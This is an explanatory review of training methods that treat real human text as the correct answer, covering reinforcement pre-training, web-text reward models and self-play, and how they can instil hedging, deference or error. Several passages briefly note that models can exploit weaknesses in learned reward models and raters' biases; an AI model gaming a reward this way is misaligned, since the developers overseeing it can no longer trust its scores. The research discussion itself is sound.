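# What a model learns to value when real human text is treated as the right answer

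## The rule and the methods that use it

Language models learn from text that people wrote for one another, such as articles, manuals, forum threads and advertisements. In several training methods, a program splits a passage in two and scores the true second part, which we call the real continuation, above any alternative, without anyone judging whether the alternatives are worse. We call any training signal that works this way a real-continuation rule. Such a rule teaches grammar and facts, but it may also teach a model to give in to others, hedge, sell things and make mistakes, because people on the web do these things and the rule treats what they wrote as the right answer.

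Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, reprint a physics forum thread as an example of the web pages in their training data. A user has quoted Richard Feynman on Fermat's principle, the law that fixes which path a ray of light takes. In the quoted lines Feynman gives what he calls the correct statement: light takes a path whose close neighbours all need almost exactly the same time. The user asks whether light therefore takes paths with many such neighbours, as well as the quickest path. Suppose the cut falls there. Here are three texts that could come next:

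- "Feynman is just saying that light takes the path that takes the least time."
- "Nearly. The neighbours are the whole condition. The time is often the least, but it need not be."
- "Find the length of the diagonal of a cuboid 20 m long, 25 m wide and 150 m high."

The least-time reply is the real one. The cuboid exercise is slightly reworded from another page in the same paper, and the reply that begins "Nearly" was made up for this example. A real-continuation rule scores the least-time reply above both. Few people would object to ranking it above the cuboid exercise, which has nothing to do with the question. But the "Nearly" reply is better physics, because Feynman offered his statement as a correction of the least-time version. The least-time reply's only advantage over it is that someone posted it in that thread.

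### Next-token prediction and preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then makes the token that really came next more probable. For a text $x_0 \dots x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the quantity to maximise is

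$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

The formula includes only the real token's probability, but probabilities must add up to one, so raising it lowers the total probability of the other tokens. If the real token had probability $p$, one step of training raises its raw score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model had given it. The scores of the most probable alternatives therefore fall the most. They recover only if those tokens appear in similar places in other documents, which is how the model comes to match the frequencies of real writing.

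Training on a large part of the web with this procedure produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Developers then train it further, in stages known as post-training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes the common recipe of next-token prediction on varied web data followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers between these two steps.

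For many tasks no formula can supply the reward, so developers collect preference data. A person, or a model following written instructions, compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give chosen responses higher scores. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, the reward model then becomes the environment in which the main model trains, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

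A preference pair and a passage cut in two can reach the training program in the same format, with an opening, a text to score higher and a text to score lower. The difference is that somebody compared the two texts in the preference pair.

### Where the rule appears

Ordinary pretraining is the oldest and by far the largest use of the rule. Fine-tuning on human answers applies the same objective to a smaller, more carefully selected set of documents. In both cases, the developer may have chosen the documents carefully, but nobody chose each sentence over possible alternatives.

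Fan and colleagues apply the rule to reward modelling. They cut mathematical web pages at an arbitrary point and treat the real continuation as chosen and the continuations of other passages as rejected. In this data, they write, "there is no explicit human notion of 'better response'". Self-play fine-tuning similarly treats example answers as chosen and the model's own earlier attempts as rejected. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) notes that it does this without any judge of preference. This can penalise correct answers. In an example from *FormulaSPIN* (2026), the reference answer is the spreadsheet formula SUM(A1:A5), and plain self-play penalises A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, which computes the same thing.

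*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) reports a finding from earlier work in which researchers trained a model to produce the next turn of a conversation. When they rewarded the model based on another model's ratings of its output, the ratings improved, but the model became less likely to produce the turn that a person had actually said. This doesn't settle whether it is better to reward high ratings or the likelihood of the real turn, but it does mean that a developer who swaps one for the other changes what the model is trained to do.

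The newest methods use the real continuation in reinforcement learning, where the model writes out its reasoning before predicting.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a method from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, turns next-token prediction into a problem with a checkable answer. One example in the paper is a short passage that begins "Electric force grows with charge", where the next word in the source is "size". The procedure runs as follows.

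1. The researchers take a body of text, in their case 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. A small model measures how uncertain the next token is at each position, and they discard the positions where it is easy to guess.
2. They give the model the text up to one of the remaining positions and ask it to reason step by step and then state the most probable next token.
3. The model makes eight separate attempts.
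4. A program compares each prediction with the real text, byte by byte. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of what follows and stops at the end of a token. Otherwise it is 0.
5. Training makes the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely, reasoning included, and the others less likely.

In the example, "size" gets 1. "Magnitude" gets 0, though a physics teacher might prefer it. The word "and" also gets 0, though it could have led to an equally true sentence.

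Dong and colleagues count the exactness of this check as a strength, because a model can find and exploit weaknesses in a learned reward model, whereas a byte comparison leaves little to exploit. That seems right, but the check offers no protection against a source text that is wrong or badly worded.

The all-or-nothing reward also favours turning a habit that most writers share into one the model always follows. Suppose that after a certain kind of opening 60% of writers put "probably" and 40% put "certainly", and nothing in the opening indicates which. Under ordinary next-token prediction, a model does best by learning the 60/40 split. Under Reinforcement Pre-Training, a model that guesses in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always guesses "probably" gets 0.6. Dong and colleagues set to zero the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model,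 so nothing else in their objective counteracts this preference. The effect follows from the arithmetic, but they did not test for it, and the mathematical solutions they used would be a poor place to look for it.

The printed samples of the model's reasoning show what the reward encourages. In one, the text is a lesson on the length of vectors that breaks off after "we can go over some". The model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods", then considers what educational materials usually put after a formula and what came next "in the original". In another, about the convergence of a series, it raises the possibility that the original answer was cut off. Dong and colleagues counted keywords in 200 responses from each of two models and found that wording typical of hypotheses, such as "probably", was 161.8% more common in this kind of reasoning than when the starting model was solving problems.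 Much of this reasoning is about what a writer would have put, which in a mathematics text is mostly the same as what is true.

The trained model has 14 billion parameters and predicted the next token correctly at 45.1% of the easiest test positions and 23.8% of the hardest, compared with 41.6% and 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted directly without reasoning. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9 to 71.1. These gains are modest and come from training on a narrow range of text. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) tested the method again and found that it did not substantially outperform its base model at predicting tokens. On a set of questions with checkable answers, Reinforcement Pre-Training raised the starting model's score from 51.2 to 56.3, while further training on the same mathematical text with ordinary next-token prediction lowered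 it to 10.7. The same documents, with the same real continuations as the standard, can therefore produce very different models depending on how the model is trained on them.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, object that the yes-or-no reward is sparse, that it needs a second model to filter out easy tokens, and that starting from a model already trained to reason makes it hard to tell what the method adds. Their alternative has the model write a thought before each prediction and rewards the thought by how much it helps:

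$$r = \log p(\text{real token} \mid \text{context, thought}) - \log \bar{p}(\text{real token} \mid \text{context})$$

Here $\bar{p}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. This reward is highest on average when the predictions match the true frequencies, so it would preserve the 60/40 split from the earlier example. The text in the document still counts as the correct answer.

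### Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data

An exact match is a strict test for anything longer than a word or two. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, instead compares the meanings of whole sentences.

1. They gather web text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and threaded conversations. They remove duplicates, mask personal information, and filter out poor documents with a mixture of fixed rules and a language model's assessment. For mathematics they add selected questions and answers.
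2. They fine-tune a base model briefly on instructions, so that it can follow the task at all.
3. They split each document into sentences and hide one. In half of the design the model sees only what came before and has to predict the next sentence. In the other half it also sees the sentence after the gap.
4. The model reasons, then marks off its prediction. It does this eight times for each gap.
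5. A judge model receives the prediction together with several sentences of the real text. It awards 1 if the prediction expresses the same content as the beginning of that text, in whatever words, and 0 if it does not.
6. Training favours the predictions that earned 1, again by comparison within the group of eight.

The last part of step 5 was added to fix a problem. At first the judge compared the prediction with only the single hidden sentence. But sentences can contain anything from a lone formula to a complete solution, and the model often wrote past the end of the hidden sentence, so the judge rejected good predictions. Allowing the prediction to match the opening of a longer stretch of text made training more stable and improved the results. On a base model with 4 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 77.8 after the instruction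 stage to 80.8, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 31.3 to 39.4.

The judge model is instructed only to decide whether two texts mean the same, not to assess their quality. In the Feynman thread, a prediction that light's travel time need not be the least would therefore earn 0, even from a judge model that could answer the physics question correctly. With a judge, the reward no longer depends on spelling, rhythm or choice of synonym, but it still depends on the claims. Whether "this may cause cracks" counts as having the same content as "this causes cracks" depends on how the judge model interprets the instruction. Li and colleagues report nothing about such hedges, and their tests cover knowledge and mathematics.

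Variants continued to appear in 2026. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* replaces the judge with a numerical measure of similarity between the predicted and real text, and *LoopRPT* adapts reinforcement pre-training to models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly.

### What it means for a score to encode a value

Here, a score encodes a value when it ranks one way of behaving above another although nobody chose that ranking. This definition applies to scores and implies nothing about what a model wants. We can test for such a ranking by comparing the scores of two versions of an answer that differ in only one respect, such as whether they include "perhaps". An encoded value may be good or bad, and people might approve of it if asked.

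*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration so far. It builds on a comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. The researchers used each reward model to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The preference data cannot explain the difference, since it was the same for both.

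Christian and colleagues then examined ten leading reward models with word lists from psychology and found the same split, with Llama-based models favouring words about achievement and Gemma-based models favouring words about relationships. The pretrained models' probabilities already showed this split before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap shrank early but persisted. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and for a third family, Qwen, even 100,000 did not close it.

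The study establishes that a reward model can inherit a ranking from pretraining, without anyone marking it in the preference data, and that the ranking can persist through a fair amount of deliberate training. It does not identify which documents, or which other choices in building the two models, produced the difference, and one-word answers are very different from conduct in a conversation.

A regularity in how people write online that a model can pick up as a standard is a web norm. Four of them matter most for an assistant that people ask for advice:

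- Deference, moving one's answer towards a claim someone else has stated: a forum user who had worked out 14 reads "it's 12" and replies "oh, you're right".
- Hedging, signalling how sure one is: a commenter writes "I think it's the fuse" where the manual has "Replace the fuse".
- Persuasion, writing to move the reader: a shop's page answers "Is this mattress worth the price?" with "Thousands of happy sleepers think so".
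- Error: the reply about Feynman and the least time.

Researchers and developers disagree about how far to trust what a model learns this way. Fan and colleagues suggest that a good part of the supervision usually credited to human preferences may already be implicit in ordinary text, which would make real writing a usable standard of quality. An opposing view is that imitation teaches a model how people behave without settling what the model values. On this view, a model that has learned how often people give in has learned a fact about people, and later training determines how it uses that fact. Other developers prefer to choose the values first and train towards them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses in training a document it calls a constitution. The document describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends, and the company holds that its content directly shapes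 what Claude does.

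## What the rule rewards depends on what it rejects

Under a real-continuation rule, the winning text in each comparison is always what a person actually wrote next. The losing text might be the next lines of an unrelated page or the model's own attempt at the same passage. Much of what the model learns depends on which of these the developer picks, because a comparison provides information only about features that differ between the two texts. The same forum reply can therefore teach a model to hedge more or less, depending on how much the losing text hedges.

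### Training a reward model on cut-up web pages

Fan and colleagues train their reward model as follows.

1. They join mathematical web pages end to end into one long stream and chop it into chunks of equal length.
2. They split each chunk, always after the same number of tokens, into an opening $p_i$ and a continuation $r_i$. The split often lands in the middle of a sentence.
3. They take a batch of $B$ chunks, up to 32 in their experiments, and have the reward model score every opening with every continuation. That gives a square table, in which $s_{ij}$ is the score of opening $i$ with continuation $j$ and the real pairs lie on the diagonal.
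4. For each opening, the real continuation counts as chosen and the other $B-1$ continuations count as rejected. The usual name for these rejected texts is in-batch negatives. Each of them is somebody's real writing in the wrong place.
5. They adjust the model to reduce the loss below, and move on to the next batch.

$$\text{loss} = \operatorname*{average}_{i\neq j}\;\big[-\log\sigma(s_{ii}-s_{ij})\big]$$

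The average runs over every pairing of an opening with a wrong continuation. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a lead in score into a probability of winning. The loss is called the Bradley–Terry loss, after a 1952 paper on ranking from paired comparisons. Each comparison contributes 0.69 if the real and wrong continuations have equal scores, and 0.05 if the real one leads by three points.

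The rule uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for one opening would change nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore include a centring term, which keeps scores near zero by penalising the square of each one. The term is also meant to limit outliers. When a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of many answers, one abnormally high score decides the winner, and noisy web comparisons can produce such scores. In the team's tests, the centring term raised the gain from this kind of selection from 2.8 points to 5.4.

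### The score that training aims at

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, worked out which scores would minimise a loss of this kind if a model could give any score to any text. Their team overlaps with Fan's. Their argument, which is mostly counting, is about image captions but also applies to openings and continuations.

Fix one opening and consider two texts, $a$ and $b$. Write $p(a)$ for how often $a$ is the real continuation of that opening, and $q(a)$ for how often $a$ turns up as a negative. If the negatives are independent of the real text, $a$ wins against $b$ with frequency $p(a)q(b)$, and $b$ wins against $a$ with frequency $p(b)q(a)$. With $\delta = s(a)-s(b)$, these comparisons contribute

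$$-p(a)q(b)\log\sigma(\delta)\;-\;p(b)q(a)\log\sigma(-\delta)$$

to the loss. The minimum lies where $\sigma(\delta)$ equals the share of these comparisons that $a$ wins, which works out as

$$\delta = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

One scoring function satisfies this for every pair of texts at once:

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+C$$

Here $x$ is the opening, $y$ is the text after it and $C$ is a constant. The fraction is a density ratio, which is how likely the text is in real writing divided by how likely it is among the negatives. Li and colleagues' loss also compares texts across openings, so $C$ is the same for all of them. Fan and colleagues' loss only compares texts that share an opening, which would let $C$ differ from one opening to the next, but the centring term removes that freedom.

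Li and colleagues credit Fan and colleagues with an "invariance theorem" in the NeurIPS 2026 conference version of their paper. The theorem gives the weight of a nuisance feature in the ideal score. A nuisance feature, such as length, varies between texts but is not what the developer wants to measure. Li and colleagues describe their result as a restatement of the theorem for their loss.

A text scores well if, for whatever reason, it is more common in real writing than among the negatives, since the formula has no term for quality.

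As an example with invented numbers, take openings in which someone describes a squeal from a car engine, and sort the replies into hedged ones ("It might be the belt") and flat ones ("It's the belt"). Suppose that 30% of the real replies hedge, and 20% of the texts in the batch do. Then in 100 comparisons, 24 pair a chosen hedged reply with a rejected flat one (0.3 × 0.8), and 14 do the reverse (0.7 × 0.2). The other 62 pair two replies of the same kind, so they carry no information about hedging. The ideal score therefore puts hedged replies ahead by log(24/14), or 0.54. The formula gives the same gap, with log(0.3/0.2) = +0.41 for a hedged reply and log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 for a flat one.

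Now keep the real replies exactly as they are and change only the texts on the losing side:

| Source of the rejected texts | How often they hedge | Score of a hedged reply | Score of a flat reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other texts in the batch | 20% | +0.41 | −0.13 |
| A model that hedges a lot | 60% | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| A model that seldom hedges | 10% | +1.10 | −0.25 |
| None (plain log-likelihood) | – | −1.20 | −0.36 |

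Real people hedge 30% of the time in every row. The rule rewards bluntness when the rejected replies come from the cautious model, and caution when they come from the blunt one. In the third row, it favors hedging by a wide margin even though 70% of the people in the data didn't hedge.

The result holds only if the negatives are independent of the chosen text and overlap with real writing. The first condition fails when the developer makes the negatives by editing the chosen text. The second fails if some feature of the real texts never occurs among the negatives, because $q$ is then zero for texts that have it and their ideal score is infinite. No actual model reaches an infinite score, but a feature that always identifies the real text can easily come to dominate the score.

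### Plain likelihood

The last row of the table uses ordinary next-token prediction as a score. The formula includes no rejected text, so the score is just $\log p(y\mid x)$, and the more common kind of reply scores higher. Here that is the flat kind, at 70% versus 30%.

A score of this kind depends on wording as well as content, and Li and colleagues ran a test that separates the two. They took a model that reads both images and text, left it unchanged, and trained only a small scorer, or head, on its internal activations. The head learned to score a real caption above an altered copy, such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" with the fence changed to blue. They then tried edits that kept a caption true. Plain log-likelihood ranked the original above the equally true edit 91% of the time. Their smaller head did so 51% of the time, which is about chance, and their larger one 29%. Both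 heads had learned to prefer real captions, but learning to reject false copies had removed most of the advantage of the original wording, and in the larger head had reversed it.

### Continuations of other openings

With in-batch negatives, $q$ is roughly the general mix of texts in the corpus. The ideal score then measures how well an ending fits its opening by comparing how likely the ending is after that opening with how likely it is anywhere in the corpus. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information.

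It follows that a habit that is equally common everywhere cancels. If 30% of all texts hedged, after every kind of opening, both replies to the question about the squeal would score log 1 = 0. Li and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. In a simple model where the share of correct statements is the same across all topics and contexts, the ideal score gives the correct and the incorrect version of a statement equal marks. (Negatives that flip a statement between its two versions can restore the distinction, provided most originals are correct.)

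Habits that vary with context still affect the reward. Suppose half the corpus is forum threads, where 50% of texts hedge, and half is manuals, where 5% do. The overall rate is 27.5%. After a forum opening, a hedged text scores +0.60 and a flat one −0.37. After a manual's opening, the scores are −1.70 and +0.27. A reward model trained on this corpus would favour hedging where people hedge more than average, and bluntness where they hedge less. If a developer then used it to score an assistant's answers, the scores would depend heavily on whether the user's message looked more like a forum post or a page from a manual.

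For the Feynman thread, a batch could supply a negative like the exercise about the cuboid, but not the reply that begins "Nearly", because nobody posted that reply. This method therefore never directly compares the least-time reply with the better answer, and how the trained model ranks the two depends on what it has generalised from other pages.

Real batches are also not a fair sample of the corpus. When Fan and colleagues allowed splits in mid-sentence, many chunks in a batch came from neighbouring stretches of one document. If the author and others on the same site hedge throughout, that hedging appears on both sides of the comparison. The ratio should therefore cancel most of what the document has in common and leave how well a continuation fits one exact spot, which seems to be the useful part. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models can pick the better response, these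 batches gave an average gain of 7.7 points. When the researchers split only at sentence boundaries, they had to discard many spans, so the batches held passages from unrelated pages, and the gain shrank to 0.8 points.

Li and colleagues found something similar with pictures. When they used only captions of other images as negatives, the model got 99% of its training comparisons right. On Multimodal RewardBench, a similar test for responses about images, it scored 55.9%, slightly below its score of 56.3% before training. With altered captions of the same image as negatives, it scored 58.2%. The differences are small but easy to explain, because a model can tell a caption about horses from one about a kitchen by topic alone.

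The cancellation also applies to the ideal score, which a trained reward model may not match closely. The reward model starts as a language model that already ranks some words above others, and Christian and colleagues found that such rankings can persist after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs. When both texts in a comparison share a feature, the comparison does nothing to correct an inherited bias for or against that feature.

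Li and colleagues ran into this with length. The same recipe produced a head that gave higher scores to short responses on a model with 2 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length) and one that gave higher scores to long responses on a model with 8 billion (+0.44). Nobody had chosen either preference, and the altered captions would lead one to expect at most a mild preference for longer responses, since two thirds were exactly as long as the originals and the rest were shorter. On a group of test questions where length happened to track the right answer, the first head was right 99.8% of the time and the second about 19%. A web norm that the comparisons don't test could affect a score in the same way.

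### The model's own attempts

In self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, the model writes the rejected texts itself. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model already trained on a set of example answers. Each round has three steps.

1. The current model answers prompts from the same set.
2. A new copy trains to tell the two sources apart. For an example answer $y$ and the current model's answer $y'$, the loss is
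$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$
where $p_t$ is the current model, $p_\theta$ the new copy, and $\lambda$ a setting that controls how far the copy moves.
3. The new copy becomes the current model.

There is no separate reward model. The score of a text is how much more likely the new copy is to produce it than the current one. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the new copy could reach the exact minimum, the update would be

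$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The density ratio appears again, this time with the model's own answers as the negatives. The update raises the probability of any feature that is more common in the example answers than in the model's, including facts, length, politeness and hedges, and lowers the probability of any feature that is less common. Chen and colleagues also prove that training can settle only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the examples.

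In the engine example with $\lambda = 2$, a model that starts out hedging 60% of the time would go to 44%, then 37%, then 33%, approaching the 30% rate in the real replies. The score of a hedged reply would rise from −0.69 to −0.39, −0.21 and −0.11, so the penalty for hedging would shrink as the model hedged less.

Chen and colleagues give an opposite example. The prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The example answer opens with a disclaimer about having no current data and then names buses. The model's first answer gives figures without qualification: 55% drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. After one round of training, its answer opens with a disclaimer and gives no percentages. This looks like a real improvement, since the figures were probably invented, but it also shows the model learning to hedge because its reference texts contain hedging.

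Chen and colleagues describe the example answers as human, but the dialogues come from UltraChat, a collection that its makers generated with OpenAI's models. The answer to the question about buses mentions lacking access to current data, which few people would say. The model was therefore learning to sound like another company's assistant. The mathematics is the same whether people or models wrote the answers, because $p_{\text{data}}$ is whatever the developer puts on the chosen side.

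The model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over successive rounds, with smaller gains each round. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed target also limits how much the model can improve, since a model that matches its examples can't improve further by training on them.

Others have had trouble getting the process to settle. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found that the average score under SPIN peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. In their explanation, the two halves of the loss cancel when the model's answer is identical to the example answer, so every possible model does equally well. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, give the same explanation and add a third text to each comparison, an answer from the model as it was before self-play, so that some difference always remains to learn from.

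That explanation covers only an extreme case. If a model matches its examples in every general habit but still answers a given prompt differently, the loss averaged over many pairs is lowest when the model doesn't change. The size of the steps may be part of the problem. With $\lambda = 1/2$, Chen and colleagues' update formula takes a model that hedges 10% of the time past the examples' 30% to 62%, and the next round takes it back to 10%. With a smaller $\lambda$, the swings grow. Chen and colleagues note that raising $\lambda$ makes training steadier as the model gets close to its target. *SPACE* keeps the loss informative by scoring real and generated answers separately, as a classifier would, but the target is still the distribution of the example answers.

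SPIN generates fresh negatives every round, so a preference for hedging disappears once the model hedges as often as the examples. A reward model that a developer trains once and then freezes keeps that preference. Suppose a developer trains one using answers from the model that hedges 10% of the time as negatives, then uses it to pick the best of 16 answers from that model. Any hedged answer beats every unhedged one, and the chance that at least one of the 16 hedges is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The selected answers would therefore hedge 81% of the time, compared with 30% for the people they are meant to imitate.

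Even within SPIN, an answer can have a high ratio without having a high probability. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that, over successive rounds, the model became less likely to produce the example answers, even though they still received higher rewards than its own answers.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a measure of the difference between two policies, or ways of responding. In this account, the reward pulls the model being trained towards a target policy, which someone still has to choose.

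### Scores that detect the author

Two teams trained reward models on pairs that set human text against a model's text, and the reward models were close to useless or worse. Such pairs are appealing because both texts are easy to get and the human text is often better.

Li and colleagues trained a head with human captions as chosen and a model's captions of the same images as rejected. On Multimodal RewardBench, it picked the better response 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In four other tests, it chose among 16 machine-written captions per image. Its choices mentioned an object that was not in the picture more often than random choices did (41% to 43% of the time, compared with 37% to 41%).

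They concluded that the head had learned to tell a human author from a model. Here, when both candidates came from models, the one that looked more human was more often the worse one. In a second experiment that supports this explanation, they trained another head with the model's own captions as chosen and altered copies of those captions as rejected. It scored 68.9%, the same as a head trained on altered human captions. Since replacing the human author on the chosen side did not lower the score, the harm came from having different authors on the two sides.

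Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure with fiction in *StoryAlign*. They wanted a reward model that could pick the best of four stories, and began by training it with unaltered human-written stories as the chosen examples and a language model's stories as the rejected ones. The reward model picked the best story less than 30% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They suggest that human and machine writing differed so much that the reward model could rely on superficial features of the language instead of the quality of the story.

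That is plausible, but the reward model can't simply have learned to recognise human writing. According to their appendix, a human story is the correct answer in 509 of the 1,133 test items, so a reliable detector of human authors would have scored at least 45%. The failed model must have learned something narrower, perhaps features of particular websites or of the particular models that wrote the rejected stories.

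Xia and colleagues repaired the data by changing which texts were compared. They gave two language models the same opening of a human story but showed only one of them the human author's continuation. The guided model's version became the chosen text and the other model's version the rejected text, so both were machine-written. They also kept about 30,000 pairs in which the chosen text was a real human story and the rejected text was a copy that a language model had damaged in a limited way, such as by spoiling the ending. Their final reward model was right 75.0% of the time. When they replaced the damaged-copy pairs with pairs of machine-written stories, accuracy fell to 69.9%, the largest drop from removing any one of their three ways of using human stories. Real stories therefore worked well as the standard when the rejected texts resembled them closely enough.

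The final reward model may still have responded to signs of human authorship. The stories it selected varied more in sentence length than the benchmark's preferred stories, and Xia and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat this feature of human prose as a sign of quality.

### Equal benchmark scores, different rewards

Editing the real text is the cleanest way to make a negative, since author, length and style can all stay the same. It also gives the developer a lot of control over what the reward model learns. A developer who made negatives by deleting "might be" from real replies about engines would teach the model to always prefer hedging, because the hedged text would be the chosen one in every comparison where hedging differed. Inserting "might be" into unhedged ones would teach the opposite, and the set of real replies could be the same in both cases.

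A standard test may not reveal which lesson a reward model has learned. Li and colleagues sorted their altered captions by how much each edit lowered the match between caption and image, as rated by an older model, CLIP. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest, with 15,000 pairs each. The two heads scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed on another benchmark. At judging which of two responses contained invented details, the large-drop head scored 72.0% and the small-drop head 78.4%. On reasoning questions the large-drop head did better, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

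CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point. The quarter with the smallest drops consisted entirely of these late edits, so the split did not cleanly separate subtle errors from obvious ones. The two heads may differ partly in whether they learned from errors early or late in a caption. Either way, a developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have had no reason to prefer one head over the other.

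Li and colleagues got their best results at choosing captions when they stopped using real text as the standard. They had a model write several answers or captions for each prompt, used an automatic checker to sort these into correct and wrong, and trained the head to score the correct ones higher. When this head chose among 16 candidates, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture was 5.1 points lower than when the model wrote its most probable caption. On the second benchmark, however, this head scored 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. The checker is also crude. In the caption tests, it only compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of what is in the picture.

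## The case for real text as the standard

Li and colleagues could replace real captions with a program's checks, but no program can check whether advice about a difficult coworker is good. For answers like this, a developer has to rely on either raters or existing human text, and there are good reasons to prefer the text.

One reason is that real text and preference labels teach many of the same things. To continue a page well, a writer has to stay on the subject, answer the question that came before and draw conclusions that follow from the facts. Raters look for the same qualities, so a model that learns to recognise a good continuation may pick up much of what preference labels would have taught it. Fan and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They took a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained on curated preference pairs, and used it to score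 a sample of their cut-up web pages. On average, it scored the real continuations about four points above the misplaced ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a four-point lead means a 98% chance of being preferred. However, telling a real continuation from a misplaced one is an easy test.

Real text also draws on more people and more knowledge than raters can provide. Millions of people have written something on the web, and no developer could hire that many raters. A rater may spend a few minutes comparing two answers about a squealing engine, while the person who wrote the forum reply may have replaced the belt. The writer also wasn't trying to please a rater. Whoever posted the least-time reply in the 2019 physics thread about Feynman had no reason to think about how a grader of AI answers would score it. Raters have biases, and a model trained on their choices can learn to exploit them.

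The labels are also free, but labels from a model cost little too. Fan and colleagues estimated the cost of producing ten preference datasets, totaling about 849,000 pairs, at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices. Generating the responses would cost $3,700 and judging them $1,979, which together is about two thirds of a cent per pair. At that rate, even 26 million pairs would cost only about $174,000. Web text saves far more when it replaces human raters, whose wages the estimate leaves out.

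### What web pages taught a reward model

Fan and colleagues tested their method on two Llama base models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and two instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion. They trained each on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, split into passages with a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page lists about 7,000 passages for each of the two training sets. The experiment therefore tested the rule on a tiny sample of the web, without the wide range of authors that makes real text attractive.

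With the best recipe, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained an average of 7.7 points on RewardBench 2. It gained 16.1 points in mathematics, 5.4 in safety and 7.4 in the other categories, which include factual accuracy and following precise instructions. The model trained only on mathematical pages and had not been trained on any preference data, so its improvement outside mathematics is the best evidence that ordinary text contains some of what models learn from preference labels.

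These figures show the highest point each score reached during training, and the scores may have peaked at different times. In a run with a smaller batch, the three groups peaked at gains of 9.6, 3.4 and 0.6. If all three had peaked together, the average over the benchmark's six categories would have risen by about 2.6 points, but it never rose by more than 1.0.

The model also started out scoring about as well as guessing, because a reward model needs a new scoring head, whose weights are random before training. Fan and colleagues tried five random heads on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and their average score was about 26% (95% interval 22.3% to 29.7%). Guessing gets about 25%, because most questions offer four responses. Training on web pages raised the score to 36.2%, while Liu and colleagues' reward model of the same size scored 74.7%.

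The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.0%, higher than some reward models of its size that had been trained on labelled preferences. But its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so some of that score may come from their choices about what makes a good answer.

Human judgement also entered through the choice of pages, and the method benefits from it. Both training sets were higher-quality selections from larger collections, and the one with better mathematical content produced an average gain of 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the other.

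Fan and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers per question, a method called best-of-N selection. The 3-billion-parameter reward model helped little when the answers came from a very small model, but it helped more as the answering model improved. The Skywork models were still better in most settings, although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model sometimes beat one of them on competition mathematics and on recognising hateful statements.

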